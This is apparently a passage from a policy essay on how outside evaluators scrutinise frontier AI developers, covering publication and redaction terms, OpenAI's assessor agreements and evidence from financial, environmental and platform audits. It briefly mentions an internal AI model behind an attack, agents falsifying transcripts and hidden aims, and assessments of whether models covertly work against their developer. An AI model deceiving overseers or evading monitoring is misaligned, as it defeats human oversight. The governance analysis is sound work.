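OpenAI also wrote its own report on the attack, drawing partly on the review. Wijk and colleagues did not see the report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope. A casual reader could easily assume they had endorsed it.

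### Why taking no payment wasn't enough

METR used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits for the investigation but took no payment from OpenAI. Even so, Wijk and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that they had worried about discouraging developers from bringing in outsiders after serious incidents, and that this affected "judgment calls" they made in drafting, editing and redacting the report. They stood by their substantive conclusions.

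METR could want to be invited back out of self-interest, since investigating AI companies is its work, but an evaluator that cared only about public safety could also worry about losing access. If a harsh report leads OpenAI and its competitors to handle the next incident privately, the public may learn less than it would have from a series of milder reports. Refusing money or finding better donors doesn't remove this pressure, because it comes from the developer's freedom to deny access.

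METR doesn't say which judgement calls the worry affected, or by how much. It may have softened a sentence or moved a doubt from the summary to a footnote. METR still deserves credit for disclosing the problem, which readers could not have discovered from the findings alone, and Accenture should make the same kind of disclosure.

### The October dispute over editorial control

In September Amodei said that embedded evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". But Reuters, citing two people familiar with the negotiations that followed, reported that as recently as 5 October both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, according to one person, Anthropic had apparently softened its position in talks with some evaluators.

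The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. One proposal was to have employees watch the embedded teams work. This would protect secrets, but few employees would speak frankly to an evaluator with a colleague listening. Another proposal would have barred evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. If this applied to individuals, it would suit Accenture, which could staff a separate team for each developer, better than METR, which has a small staff. Applying it to whole organisations would conflict with Accenture's plan to evaluate several developers.

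Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria and conclusions, and decide what to publish. With new firms, Anthropic reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the firms learned how its models operate and built a working relationship.

OpenAI replied that it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

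Both replies leave the companies with plenty of influence. Reuters saw an existing contract that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is confidential. The developer may therefore not need the right to approve the full text, because it can withhold consent for the evidence and leave the evaluator with a conclusion that sounds unsupported.

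### Does Faculty count as a new firm?

Neither Anthropic nor Faculty appears to have said publicly whether Anthropic treats Faculty as a new firm, and Reuters' reporting doesn't make it clear. When Anthropic announced the partnership, it said the details of access and reporting were still being worked out. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that "independence and transparency are critical", but this doesn't make clear who has final say over a report.

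Faculty appears to be new to Anthropic, since its known work on frontier models was for other developers, including OpenAI. A week after the Reuters story, METR, which had already reviewed Anthropic's Risk Reports, received the right to publish without prior approval. This is consistent with Anthropic's distinction between new and familiar evaluators. But Faculty may have done confidential work for Anthropic before, or negotiated better terms since the story.

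If Faculty counts as new, Anthropic can approve its reports, and readers should treat them as statements that both companies were willing to make. A favourable report might be honest, but readers couldn't tell it from one that Anthropic had softened. Anthropic also doesn't appear to have explained how a new firm moves to the other group. If a firm must first write reports that Anthropic will approve, it has a strong reason to be agreeable at the start, and it may find the habit hard to break.

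Anthropic is reasonably concerned that a new evaluator that doesn't know its systems could misread a result or accidentally reveal a secret. But the right to comment on drafts and redact secrets would address both risks. A right to approve publication would add little except the power to block accurate criticism.

### OpenAI's November agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, Transluce, METR and Goodfire. Apollo and Transluce have given the fullest accounts of their terms, while what is known of METR's and Goodfire's comes mostly from OpenAI. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will follow models from training through to use inside the company. METR's assessment concerns OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour.

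| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Monitoring and debugging training runs by studying model internals |
| Duration | Four months | Not known | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Not known |
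| Access | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Selected models, raw chains of thought, tests, transcripts, safety documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
| Interviews | Staff whom OpenAI selects | None mentioned | Researchers whom OpenAI approves | None mentioned |
| Redaction | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Not known | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Not known |
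| Publication | Two reports | Not known | One report, with no results on internal-only models | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring systems.

Some of these terms are better than the ones Wijk and colleagues had in August. Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI may not redact a finding just because it is embarrassing. Apollo may explain how any redactions affect its conclusions, and it will publish the questions it couldn't assess. Transluce can take a disagreement about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also raise concerns with the committee directly.

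Transluce is barred from publishing results about internal-only models, which is a step backwards. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was internal-only, and Wijk and colleagues were able to tell the public what it had done. If Transluce found similar behaviour in an internal-only model, it could tell the committee but could not include the finding in its public report. The public would then have to rely on OpenAI or another assessor to disclose it.

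Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to an explanation from Apollo that thezvi quotes. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager ignored a warning about a model. If Apollo finds an email that proves this, it can publish the fact, subject to redaction. If the warning was spoken, Apollo needs OpenAI to confirm it, and can otherwise say only that OpenAI declined to attest. This rule guards against gossip and honest mistakes, but it also gives OpenAI a say over the evidence least likely to be in writing.

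### Is this employee-like access?

In September, Altman had promised assessors access like an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. If an employee not approved by OpenAI contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This makes it almost impossible for employees to confide in an assessor without OpenAI finding out.

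Mother Jones adds that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for reasons of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection". Each could be a good reason in a particular case, but together they could allow OpenAI to withhold a great deal. The article also criticises OpenAI for setting different terms for each assessor.

OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak with employees who are not on the approved list and can request official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its frontier assurance work, called the access "deep" and said it covers some of OpenAI's most sensitive tools and models. That is fair in that few outsiders have ever seen a frontier developer's unreleased checkpoints. But the access OpenAI describes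 is useful mainly for investigating chosen questions, and an employee can also come across problems that nobody thought to ask about.

thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety procedures. Accounting firms and consultancies are well suited to that job, but they would need access to Slack messages and internal records, and the freedom to choose whom they interview, so the November terms would suit them particularly badly.

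Thezvi nevertheless considers all four organisations good choices and would rather have these pilots than none, though Goodfire's work looks to thezvi more like a contract job for OpenAI. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but an assessor is in an odd position when the company it assesses has considered buying it.

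### The dismissed researchers

Some of the sharpest critics had recently worked at OpenAI. The company had dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. According to thezvi, the three were closely involved with the METR report on Hugging Face. Thezvi takes no position on whether the dismissals were justified, and the public evidence is inconclusive. A company is entitled to discipline staff who leak its secrets, even to people with good intentions.

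The three argue that the November arrangements make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls that in his last week at the company he watched outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access. He says he asked colleagues why this was happening when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. The three former employees have reason to be angry with OpenAI, but their complaint about access matches the terms that the assessors themselves published.

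The dismissals could affect later evaluations even if OpenAI was right. Employees considering talking to Apollo now know they could be fired for misjudging what they may share, and most would say less than the rules allow. Unless OpenAI tells its employees clearly what they can discuss, assessors may get poor answers even from staff who are willing to help.

### Publication terms that credible scrutiny needs

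An evaluator should let the developer check a draft for errors but keep the final decision on every sentence. The developer should be able to correct mistakes like the "PHASEONE" misunderstanding. Comments on emphasis and tone are harder to justify, though they may sometimes be right. The developer could comment only in writing, and the evaluator could publish a short summary of what it changed in response. If the developer still disagrees, it can publish a rebuttal, which would be more informative than a report the two sides quietly negotiated.

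The contract should allow redactions only on narrow grounds, such as trade secrets, personal data and details that would help an attacker. "Non-public information" is far too broad a ground, because the evaluator's purpose is to see what the public can't. Apollo's rule against removing a finding because it is unfavourable is a good start. It won't prevent every dispute because, as a person with experience of such negotiations told Reuters, information that matters commercially can also matter for judging risk. OpenAI's handling of the agents' chains of thought is a decent compromise for these cases. It limited verbatim quotation but let the researchers paraphrase, so readers still learned roughly what the agents had reasoned.

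The evaluator also needs an unconditional right to disclose that redactions were made, where they are, and whether they affect the conclusions. The developer shouldn't be able to redact this disclosure. The right should also cover requests for access that the developer refused, as it does in Transluce's agreement. These disclosures reveal none of the developer's secrets and make it harder to hide an important omission behind a technically accurate report.

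The developer's review should have a deadline, after which the evaluator may publish. The Hugging Face researchers finished their last visit on 16 August and published on 26 August, so OpenAI reviewed a long and sensitive report within ten days, although it had already seen earlier versions. Fixing a flaw in a safeguard may take longer. OpenAI's protocols for the November assessments provide for responsible disclosure periods, a computer security term for time to fix a flaw before anyone publishes the details. If a fix will take longer than the deadline allows, the evaluator could publish its overall conclusion on time and add the details once the flaw is fixed.

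Some findings will be too sensitive to publish, so the evaluator needs a way to report them confidentially to someone who can act on them. Transluce will send its complete report to the Safety and Security Committee, which is much better than leaving it with the managers whose work it criticises. But the committee belongs to the foundation that oversees OpenAI, and its members may be reluctant to delay an important product. A regulator with technical staff would be a safer recipient, especially for findings about internal-only models, which the public cannot test.

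Finally, the developer should not be able to punish an evaluator for what it finds. The researchers' letter demands protection from retaliation, but a promise not to retaliate would be hard to enforce, because a developer can stop inviting an evaluator without giving a reason. It would help to give evaluators a fixed term that covers several reports, and to let the developer end it early only for stated reasons that the evaluator may publish. Accenture would need broader protection than METR, because Anthropic could retaliate through the Claude partnership without touching the evaluation contract. Employees who speak to evaluators in good faith need protection too.

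Even a contract with all these terms wouldn't remove METR's original worry. A promise from OpenAI not to punish METR for a harsh report wouldn't bind Google or Meta, which could read the report and decide never to give METR access. That worry will persist for as long as developers can choose whether to give evaluators access.

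## Does payment by the company under review change what auditors find?

METR took no money from OpenAI but still worried about discouraging developers from inviting outside evaluators. An evaluator paid by the developer has the same worry and also risks losing its fee. Other industries have used client-paid inspectors for decades, and the best evidence from them suggests that client payment can badly distort reports, although much depends on whether anyone checks the inspectors' work.

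### A worked illustration

Suppose an auditor finds something embarrassing and could leave it out of the report. Let d be the chance that someone later discovers the omission, and L what the auditor would then lose in lawsuits, fines and other clients. Let q be the chance that reporting the problem costs the auditor this client, and R the value of all future business with that client. The auditor gains by candour when

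d × L > q × R

The numbers below are invented. In the first case the client buys only audits, worth $15 million to the auditor over the coming years. In the second it also buys $100 million of consulting.

| | Audit fees alone | Audit fees and consulting |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of discovery (d) | 10% | 10% |
| Loss if discovered (L) | $40 million | $40 million |
| **Expected cost of omission (d × L)** | **$4 million** | **$4 million** |
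| Chance that candour costs the client (q) | 20% | 20% |
| Future business with the client (R) | $15 million | $115 million |
| **Expected cost of candour (q × R)** | **$3 million** | **$23 million** |

An auditor that earns only audit fees is $1 million better off reporting the problem, but one that also earns consulting fees is $19 million better off leaving it out. For reporting to become the more profitable choice again, the chance of discovery would have to rise above 57.5%, or the resulting loss above $230 million.

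If the chance of discovery were 2%, the expected cost of omitting a finding would be only $0.8 million, and even the auditor with no consulting work to protect would have a reason to omit it.

The illustration gives only a rough idea of when payment is likely to affect what auditors report. Many auditors would report the problem out of conscience, even if it lost them money. The illustration also treats a firm as one person, but the partner who writes the report may care far more about this client than the firm does.

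### The Gujarat experiment

The best causal evidence comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Plants there that are likely to pollute heavily must submit a yearly environmental audit by an outside firm, which they choose and pay. The auditors visit in three seasons, measure pollutants in the plant's air and water, and report to the state regulator.

The rules barred an audit firm from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certification. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the area, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

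Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their sample was 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They picked about half at random for a reform that ran through 2009 and 2010 and had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
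2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditors' readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

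The other plants kept the old system. Towards the end, the colleges also made surprise visits to some of the plants, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports under each system with what was coming out of the chimneys and drains.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the re-checks found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the re-checks, so auditors seem to have made up numbers that would pass without looking too good. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit.

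The reform cut these false passes by about 80%, but 39% of auditors' particulate readings were still just under the limit, compared with 14% of re-checks. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. They were 18 percentage points less likely to report a passing reading at plants in the reformed system than at plants in the old one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

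The reformed group also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, its average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for some of that difference, and capping the top 1% of readings shrinks it to 0.11. Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The worst polluters had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, mostly for extreme violations.

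The Gujarat experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, re-checks and accuracy bonuses, because the sample was too small to test each alone. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began, which suggests that they helped, but this is weaker evidence because it is a comparison over time. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much more honestly auditors would have reported if the only change had been that plants no longer paid them.

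Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depended on one another. A plant could bribe a centrally paid auditor if nobody checked the readings, and re-checks would do little if plants could still choose a lenient auditor. In the illustration's terms, assignment and central payment reduce q × R, while re-checks raise d. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, the results persuaded the regulator to require random assignment in 2015.

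### When bond issuers began to pay

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. The two best-known American agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), used to charge the investors who relied on their ratings. Moody's switched to charging the companies that issued the bonds in 1970, and S&P did the same in 1974. In the four years between, both agencies rated the same bonds, but issuers paid Moody's while investors paid S&P.

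*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares S&P's ratings with Moody's. S&P's ratings were lower while investors paid S&P, and rose to match Moody's once issuers paid instead. They rose only for bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality, where S&P had a greater conflict of interest. The switch was not randomised, but a general improvement in companies' finances would have raised Moody's ratings too, so it would not explain why S&P's caught up.

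A higher rating isn't necessarily less accurate. Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, points out that a contract with the issuer should help an agency get private information. Bonsall found that agencies paid by issuers became better and quicker at predicting defaults, relative to agencies paid by investors. On this reading, S&P's ratings were too low when it had less information.

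Both accounts could be partly true, since a paying client may tell the agency more and also make it more reluctant to use what it learns. Duflo and colleagues cite a later study in which Strobl and Xia compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, where one agency was paid by issuers and the other by investors. The gap between the ratings was wider where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake, which is easier to explain by a wish to please issuers than by better information.

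Bonsall's point is relevant to AI evaluations because evaluators constantly lack information. But a developer can share information without paying for the evaluation, as OpenAI has agreed to do with Transluce.

### Andersen and Enron

Arthur Andersen was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world when its client Enron, an energy company, collapsed in 2001. Enron had kept some of its dealings off its books. It had paid Andersen $27 million for consulting on top of audit fees, according to the Los Angeles Times (2002).

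Fox News (2015) describes a February 2001 meeting at which Andersen discussed the conflicts of interest of Andrew Fastow, Enron's finance chief, who was earning money from a partnership that did business with Enron. Andersen estimated that fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year, judged that it could manage the risks, and kept the client.

This is close to the calculation in the illustration, and Andersen got it badly wrong. It estimated a large R and apparently a small d × L, and then the scandal destroyed the firm. A jury convicted it of obstructing justice, and little of the firm was left by the time the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005. The risk of ruin makes a firm careful only if its decision-makers think ruin is likely.

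Enron is weaker evidence about consulting in particular. Rick Antle, an accounting professor at Yale, told the Los Angeles Times in January 2002 that "If you tell your client 'no' too many times, you don't have a client". That pressure exists whether or not the auditor sells consulting. He also said it was too early to tell whether the high fees had influenced Andersen. People also remember Enron because the audit failed, and they rarely hear about the firms that sold consulting to clients and still audited them well.

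### Do consulting fees weaken financial audits?

Researchers have looked for the effect across large numbers of audits, and it has been surprisingly hard to find. They often study going-concern opinions, in which an auditor warns that a client may not survive the coming year. Companies dread these warnings, so we might expect an auditor afraid of losing consulting work to withhold them.

*Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) found no significant link between auditors' willingness to issue such warnings and their non-audit fees, audit fees or total fees. The result held up under several other analyses of the data. Most research in the next few years also found little or no effect on auditors' conclusions, although some evidence suggested that consulting made investors trust the auditors less. In Australia, researchers have found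 that auditors with higher non-audit fees gave fewer warnings but also made fewer mistakes about which companies would fail. This finding doesn't fully support either side of the argument, and it resembles Bonsall's finding about ratings.

These results are probably the best evidence in Accenture's favour, since they suggest that a firm can sell a client other services and still tell it unwelcome things. But they compare auditors who had more to lose with auditors who had less. Clients paid all of them, so the results don't test the effect of client payment itself.

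Auditors also take a risk if they are lenient in going-concern opinions. If a company goes bankrupt a few months after its auditor raised no doubts, people will notice and the shareholders may sue, so both d and L are high. An auditor could be strict about these opinions and still give clients the benefit of the doubt on questions that nobody will revisit. The studies are therefore much less reassuring about mistakes that are unlikely to be noticed than about conspicuous, expensive ones.

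### Bias the auditor doesn't notice

The illustration assumes that an auditor knows the truth and then decides whether to report it. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, suspected that bias enters earlier, while the auditor is still working out the truth.

In their first experiment, 139 auditors from one of the Big Four firms read five accounting problems that the rules didn't clearly settle. Half read that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and the other half that they were working for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, and those working for the investor 21%. The company's auditors also put more favourable figures on the accounts, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

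An eight-point gap is modest, but one sentence about who had hired the auditors was apparently enough to produce it. The auditors had good reason to be on guard, since they had all recently moved from Arthur Andersen after its collapse and had signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias". There was also no real client, nobody who would see their answers and complain, and no fee at stake.

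The second experiment put 112 members of the public and students into groups of four. Each group had a buyer and a seller of a fictional company, each with an agent to advise them. After giving their public advice, the agents privately told the experimenters what they thought the company was worth. They earned extra money if this private figure came close to the $14 million that a panel of professors had settled on, so they had a financial reason to be impartial. The private valuations still averaged $17.6 million among sellers' agents and $9.8 million among buyers' agents.

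Moore and colleagues also varied how the agents were paid. Some got a flat fee, some a share of their client's gains, and some the hope of future business. The form of payment made no significant difference to their private estimates. The agents knew that their role had affected their estimates, but they had little idea how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered them by about $130,000, though their estimates were $4.2 million below the professors'.

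A third experiment varied how well agents knew their clients, and every agent received a flat fee. Agents who never met their client seemed somewhat less biased, but the difference could have been due to chance. When agents were offered a bet on the accuracy of their private figures, 57% took it, but only 25% were accurate enough to win.

These results don't rule out an effect of money. Only 56 people played agents in the second experiment, split among three kinds of payment, and the sums were a few dollars, so only a large effect would have shown up. Moore and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody in the experiments faced punishment for fraud, as a real auditor would, and that people may have stuck to their public figures simply to seem consistent.

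The Gujarat results also complicate the psychological account. The same firms reported more honestly when somebody else paid and checked them, which shouldn't have helped so much if their bias were entirely unconscious. Most of them had probably been misreporting knowingly, since nobody invents a soot reading unconsciously. Incentives seem to work well against deliberate misreporting of facts that a second person can measure. There is less reason to expect them to fix a sincere but slanted judgement about an ambiguous case.

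If that is right, disclosing the conflict may not fix it either. Management And Accounting Web summarises an earlier argument by Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore that investors can't accurately correct for a conflict of interest they have read about, and that disclosing one could make the auditor more biased. Disclosure is still better than secrecy, but a reader who knows that Accenture sells Claude can't calculate how much to discount its report.

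### What carries over to AI evaluation

Evaluators of frontier AI models have only a handful of potential clients, and a harsh report on one developer may put off the rest. An auditor who annoyed one factory in Gujarat, by contrast, could look for work at hundreds of others. Accenture could also lose revenue from its Claude-related work if it reported harshly on Anthropic.

The shortage of evaluators, however, lowers q, because a developer that has publicly promised outside scrutiny would look bad if it dropped one of the few organisations able to provide it. This applies mostly to specialists with rare skills, and perhaps only until the field grows. Duflo and colleagues note that reputation can work better in concentrated markets, but add that even very concentrated ones in the United States have failed to keep reports reliable without regulatory oversight.

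The lack of standards probably matters more. Gujarat had a numerical limit for particulates, and a second team could measure the same chimney ten days later. Some AI tests also produce numbers that others can check. If an evaluator reports that a model solved 12 of 50 hacking tasks, another evaluator can run the same tasks on the same version of the model. The Gujarat evidence should apply fairly well to these tests, and re-checks would be a good deterrent.

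Alignment assessments look much more like Moore's accounting problems. If an agent falsifies part of its own transcript, one evaluator might call this a harmless experiment and another an early sign of deception, and neither would be breaking a rule. An evaluator who wants to keep the client, or who has come to share the client's view, can write a reassuring report in which every sentence is true. Payment is therefore less likely to make evaluators invent results than to change what they emphasize and when they give the benefit of the doubt, a kind of bias that is hard to prove.

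Errors in evaluating a model may also never surface. When a company fails soon after a clean audit report, its auditor has to explain the report. An evaluator who overlooks a model's hidden aims may never have to explain the mistake. Even the break-ins during Irregular's tests, which were concrete events with victims, went unnoticed for about three months. For the riskiest questions about frontier models, the 2% version of the illustration seems more realistic than the 10% version. The reassuring studies of going-concern opinions cover a setting where errors are much more likely to be discovered, so they shouldn't be taken as evidence that a consultancy's other work is harmless when it evaluates frontier models.

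Honest findings may also achieve less than they did in Gujarat, where the regulator had disconnected the utilities of about one in ten of the audited plants in the year before the experiment. Most reports on frontier models go to the public and the developer, and usually no authority has to act on them.

None of this research studied AI evaluators. If anyone has compared their findings when the developer pays with their findings when someone else does, the result isn't widely known. Existing engagements would make a poor comparison because the evaluators also differ in skill, access and subject. METR's admission about its judgement calls concerns access rather than payment, so it doesn't settle the question.

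Moore's first experiment would be easy to repeat, though. Researchers could give experienced evaluators the same ambiguous transcripts, tell half of them that the developer had hired them and the other half that an insurer had, and count how many in each group called the model deceptive. They could use old transcripts, so no developer would have to reveal anything new.

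## What happened when the law made companies hire auditors for their algorithms?

Private firms already audit algorithms for paying clients because two laws require it. The European Union's Digital Services Act makes the largest online platforms and search engines commission a yearly audit. New York City's Local Law 144 requires the same of employers that use software to screen job applicants. Neither law deals with frontier models, but the big accounting firms did most of the European audits, so their reports show how such firms handle a client's algorithm that they didn't build.

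### What European law requires

The audit duty applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 37 of the Act, an outside organisation must check every year whether each service met its obligations, from answering complaints to managing "systemic risks" such as harm to elections or children. Each service chooses and pays its own auditor, as factories did under Gujarat's old system.

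The auditor can't sell the platform other services related to the audited matters in the year before or after the audit. It can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result. The platform must give it access to the relevant data and premises. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) calls this the first major attempt by a regulator to verify platforms' disclosures systematically through independent assessment.

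The rule on other services allows auditors to do unrelated work for the platforms. Tech Policy Press' *5 things to know about the Digital Services Act's first risk assessments* reports that many of the auditors had existing relationships with the platforms. Auditors' declarations of independence can also be hard to interpret. FTI Consulting, which audited X (formerly Twitter), declared in X's *Independent Audit* (2024) that nobody on the audit team had worked on X matters in the previous 12 months. But Article 37 applies to the whole organisation, and the declaration doesn't make clear whether other FTI staff had done related work. FTI said it had checked for conflicts of interest. It declined to attach proof of its expertise because the report might be shared without limit.

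The auditor grades compliance with each duty as positive, positive with comments, or negative, and must recommend fixes for any grade below positive. A negative grade on any duty makes the overall opinion negative. The platform must then explain how it responded to the recommendations. According to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the platform must publish the audit report three months after the audit ends, though it can remove confidential information.

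### What the auditors concluded

EY, Deloitte and KPMG did 17 of the first 19 audits, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025). Of the other two, FTI audited X and a smaller specialist, Holistic AI, audited Wikipedia.

The overall audit opinions reveal very little, because most were negative. KPMG initially counted negative reports for 18 of the 19 services audited in the first year. Its later *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) puts the first-year share at 84%, or 16 services, probably because it classified reports without a clear overall opinion differently. In the second year, 19 of 23 services received a negative opinion.

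The grades for individual duties are more informative. Positive opinions rose from 72% in the first year to 79% in the second, and negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. These percentages apparently leave out duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion, so they would look better if auditors gave no conclusion instead of a negative opinion. KPMG also did some of the audits, so it isn't a neutral judge of whether compliance is improving.

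The second-year results differ a lot by duty:

| Duty | Positive | With comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling people who report content what the platform decided and how to challenge it | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |
| Publishing the required figures on content moderation | 43% | 30% | 22% | 4% |
| Keeping the documents behind risk assessments | 87% | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| Avoiding deceptive design | 50% | 30% | 5% | 15% |
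| Identifying systemic risks | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Reducing those risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

Auditors were quite willing to fail paying clients on the first two duties, which counts in favour of large firms. But the evidence is clearest for these duties, since a regulator could find out whether a platform had sent a notice. A negative grade may also have done little harm to the auditor's relationship with its client when nearly every platform was getting at least one.

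Auditors' findings on systemic risks were mostly comments. This may be because the platforms are better at managing risks than at sending notices, but the reports suggest another explanation.

### Grading a platform by its own definitions

Albert read all 19 first-year reports and found that auditors had mostly checked procedure when they examined systemic risks. They checked that a platform had a documented process and had linked each risk to some response. For example, the Act requires a new risk assessment before a platform launches a feature likely to have a critical impact on its risks. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer policies on when to do one. They didn't identify a launch that should have had one. Doing so would have required them to decide what "critical" means.

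EY avoided such decisions by stating in its contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, that it would not give opinions on legal interpretation (Holznagel, 2025, *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*). EY copied out the text of the law and, where Meta had defined a vague term, used Meta's definition. Facebook took "timely" handling of complaints to mean within 72 hours, and "frequently" posting illegal content to mean seven violations in a year, after which it would block the user for 24 hours. An auditor who applies these definitions can check whether Facebook met its 72-hour limit, but can't judge whether that limit is too long.

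EY, KPMG and Deloitte also declined to give any assurance on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". EY explained that algorithms may not work as intended and can reproduce their programmers' biases. Holznagel reasonably replies that this is a reason to examine them. KPMG found that negative audit opinions on recommender systems, which choose what users see, disappeared in the second year. This gives little reassurance about the algorithms themselves, because the duties KPMG counted were to explain the main factors behind recommendations and to offer a version that doesn't profile the user. A platform could do both and still promote dangerous content.

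The auditors have a decent defence, since nobody had settled what good risk management looks like and an auditor who invents a standard is close to making law. But FTI managed to be more specific when it judged whether X's terms of service were in plain language. It ran readability tests and disclosed the benchmark, so readers who disagreed could at least see what it had measured.

A frontier developer's safety policy is full of words like "critical" and "significant". An accounting firm that worked as EY did would confirm that the developer followed its policy as the developer interpreted those words. This confirmation has some value, but a reader could easily mistake it for a judgement that the policy was good.

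### Silence during investigations

Auditors also gave no conclusion on obligations that the European Commission was already investigating. EY left out 14 of Facebook's obligations, and KPMG left out six of TikTok's. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO had advised auditors to do this in many cases, saying the Commission might hold important evidence they hadn't seen.

This argument is weak, because someone else may always have better evidence, and an auditor can say that its opinion rests on the evidence it saw. Albert suspects that the firms feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them. That is understandable, but it leaves unaudited the duties where there is most reason to suspect a breach. FTI examined X's risk management despite an open investigation, and added that its report did not prejudge any proceedings.

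### X's auditor and the Commission

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million. Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, notes that this was the first non-compliance decision against a platform under the Act. The decision covers three duties, so the Commission's findings can be compared with FTI's from 16 months earlier.

| Duty | FTI, August 2024 | Commission, December 2025 |
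|---|---|---|
| Avoiding deceptive design | X had no proper process for spotting deceptive designs | X's paid blue checkmark deceived users |
| Keeping a public archive of advertisements | X complied, though the archive was impractical to search | X breached the duty |
| Giving researchers access to public data | Not discussed in the summary of findings | X breached the duty |

Both criticised X over deceptive design, but for different things. FTI criticised the lack of a process and recommended staff training, focus groups and quality checks. An audit that checks procedures can miss even a conspicuous problem with the product. Every user could see the blue checkmark, but FTI did not identify it as deceptive in its 72 summary findings.

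X's advertising archive is the best comparison, because FTI and the European Commission reached opposite conclusions about it. A platform must let the public search its archive by several criteria and let outside software query it through an application programming interface (API). The Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) found that people could search X's archive for only one advertiser in one country at a time. X also made them wait 200 seconds for results that its system could deliver in 15.

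Part of the disagreement is about criteria. The Commission had issued no guidance on these archives, and FTI may have thought that advertiser, country and date counted as several criteria. The Commission answered that the law applied without guidance and such a narrow search would defeat the purpose of the archive.

The Commission also had better evidence. A researcher had collected 31,362 advertisements that X showed to 151 users in France between September 2023 and April 2024, and then searched the archive for two samples of them. It contained only 52% of one sample and 58% of the other. Those months fall within FTI's audit year, so the archive can't have become incomplete only after the audit. FTI's summary mentions no comparable search.

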